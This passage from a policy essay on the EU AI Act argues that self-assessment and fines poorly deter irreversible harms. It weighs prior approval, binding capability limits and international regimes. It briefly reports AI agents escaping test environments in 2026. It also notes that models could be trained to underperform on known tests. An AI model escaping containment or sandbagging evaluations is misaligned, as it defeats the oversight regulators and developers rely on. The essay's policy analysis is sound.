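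This criticism is strongest where the damage cannot be undone. The high-risk rules mostly let a company assess its own product and leave the authorities to act if something goes wrong. That is tolerable for a hiring tool, because officials can order a recall and courts can award compensation to rejected applicants. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, or undo a successful attack on a power grid.

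Even the maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover may not deter companies enough. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion expects to earn an extra €1 billion by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. If it puts the chance of the maximum €600 million fine at 10%, the expected fine is only €60 million. Losing the European market would harm the company more, but it may doubt that the Commission would exclude it.

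Lawmakers could require prior approval, as they do for new medicines. The developer would submit its evidence and could not release the model until a regulator agreed. Lawmakers could also write binding limits into the law. For example, a limit on the share of simulated company networks that a model can break into would apply to both Alder's developer and a rival with laxer criteria.

Anthropic chose to restrict access to Claude Mythos to vetted users, which Mondaq notes is the kind of measure that guidance on systemic risk recommends. A less cautious company with a similar model could have decided that monitoring was enough, and the AI Office would have had to prove that this was inadequate.

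If the law required prior approval, the AI Office would either approve models too easily or keep developers waiting for months, because it has too few people to examine every advanced model in depth. Large companies can survive a long wait better than their smaller rivals. Approval before release would also have come too late to stop the AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026. To prevent those incidents, the law would have to cover training and internal testing, which the Act largely does not regulate.

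A European licence would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a model that Europeans could download. This is one reason to look beyond EU law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes combining national regulation with international institutions modelled on those for nuclear technology. *A law for foundation models* points to research on dangerous viruses, which governments regulate strictly and have at times halted.

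Binding limits need fewer officials, because the law sets in advance which results are unacceptable. But they require reliable tests, and a company could train its model to do badly on a known test without making it safer. The regulator would have to keep some tests secret and replace them as models improved. This kind of testing is realistic for a few dangers with measurable results, such as breaking into networks, but not yet for loss of control, which nobody knows how to measure well.

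The most practical version would set legal limits for a few measurable dangers and require a licence only for models that exceed them. Most developers would never need one, and officials could concentrate on the few models most likely to cause irreversible harm. Parliament's list of duties included no such limits, even for very dangerous models, and was far too demanding for university laboratories.
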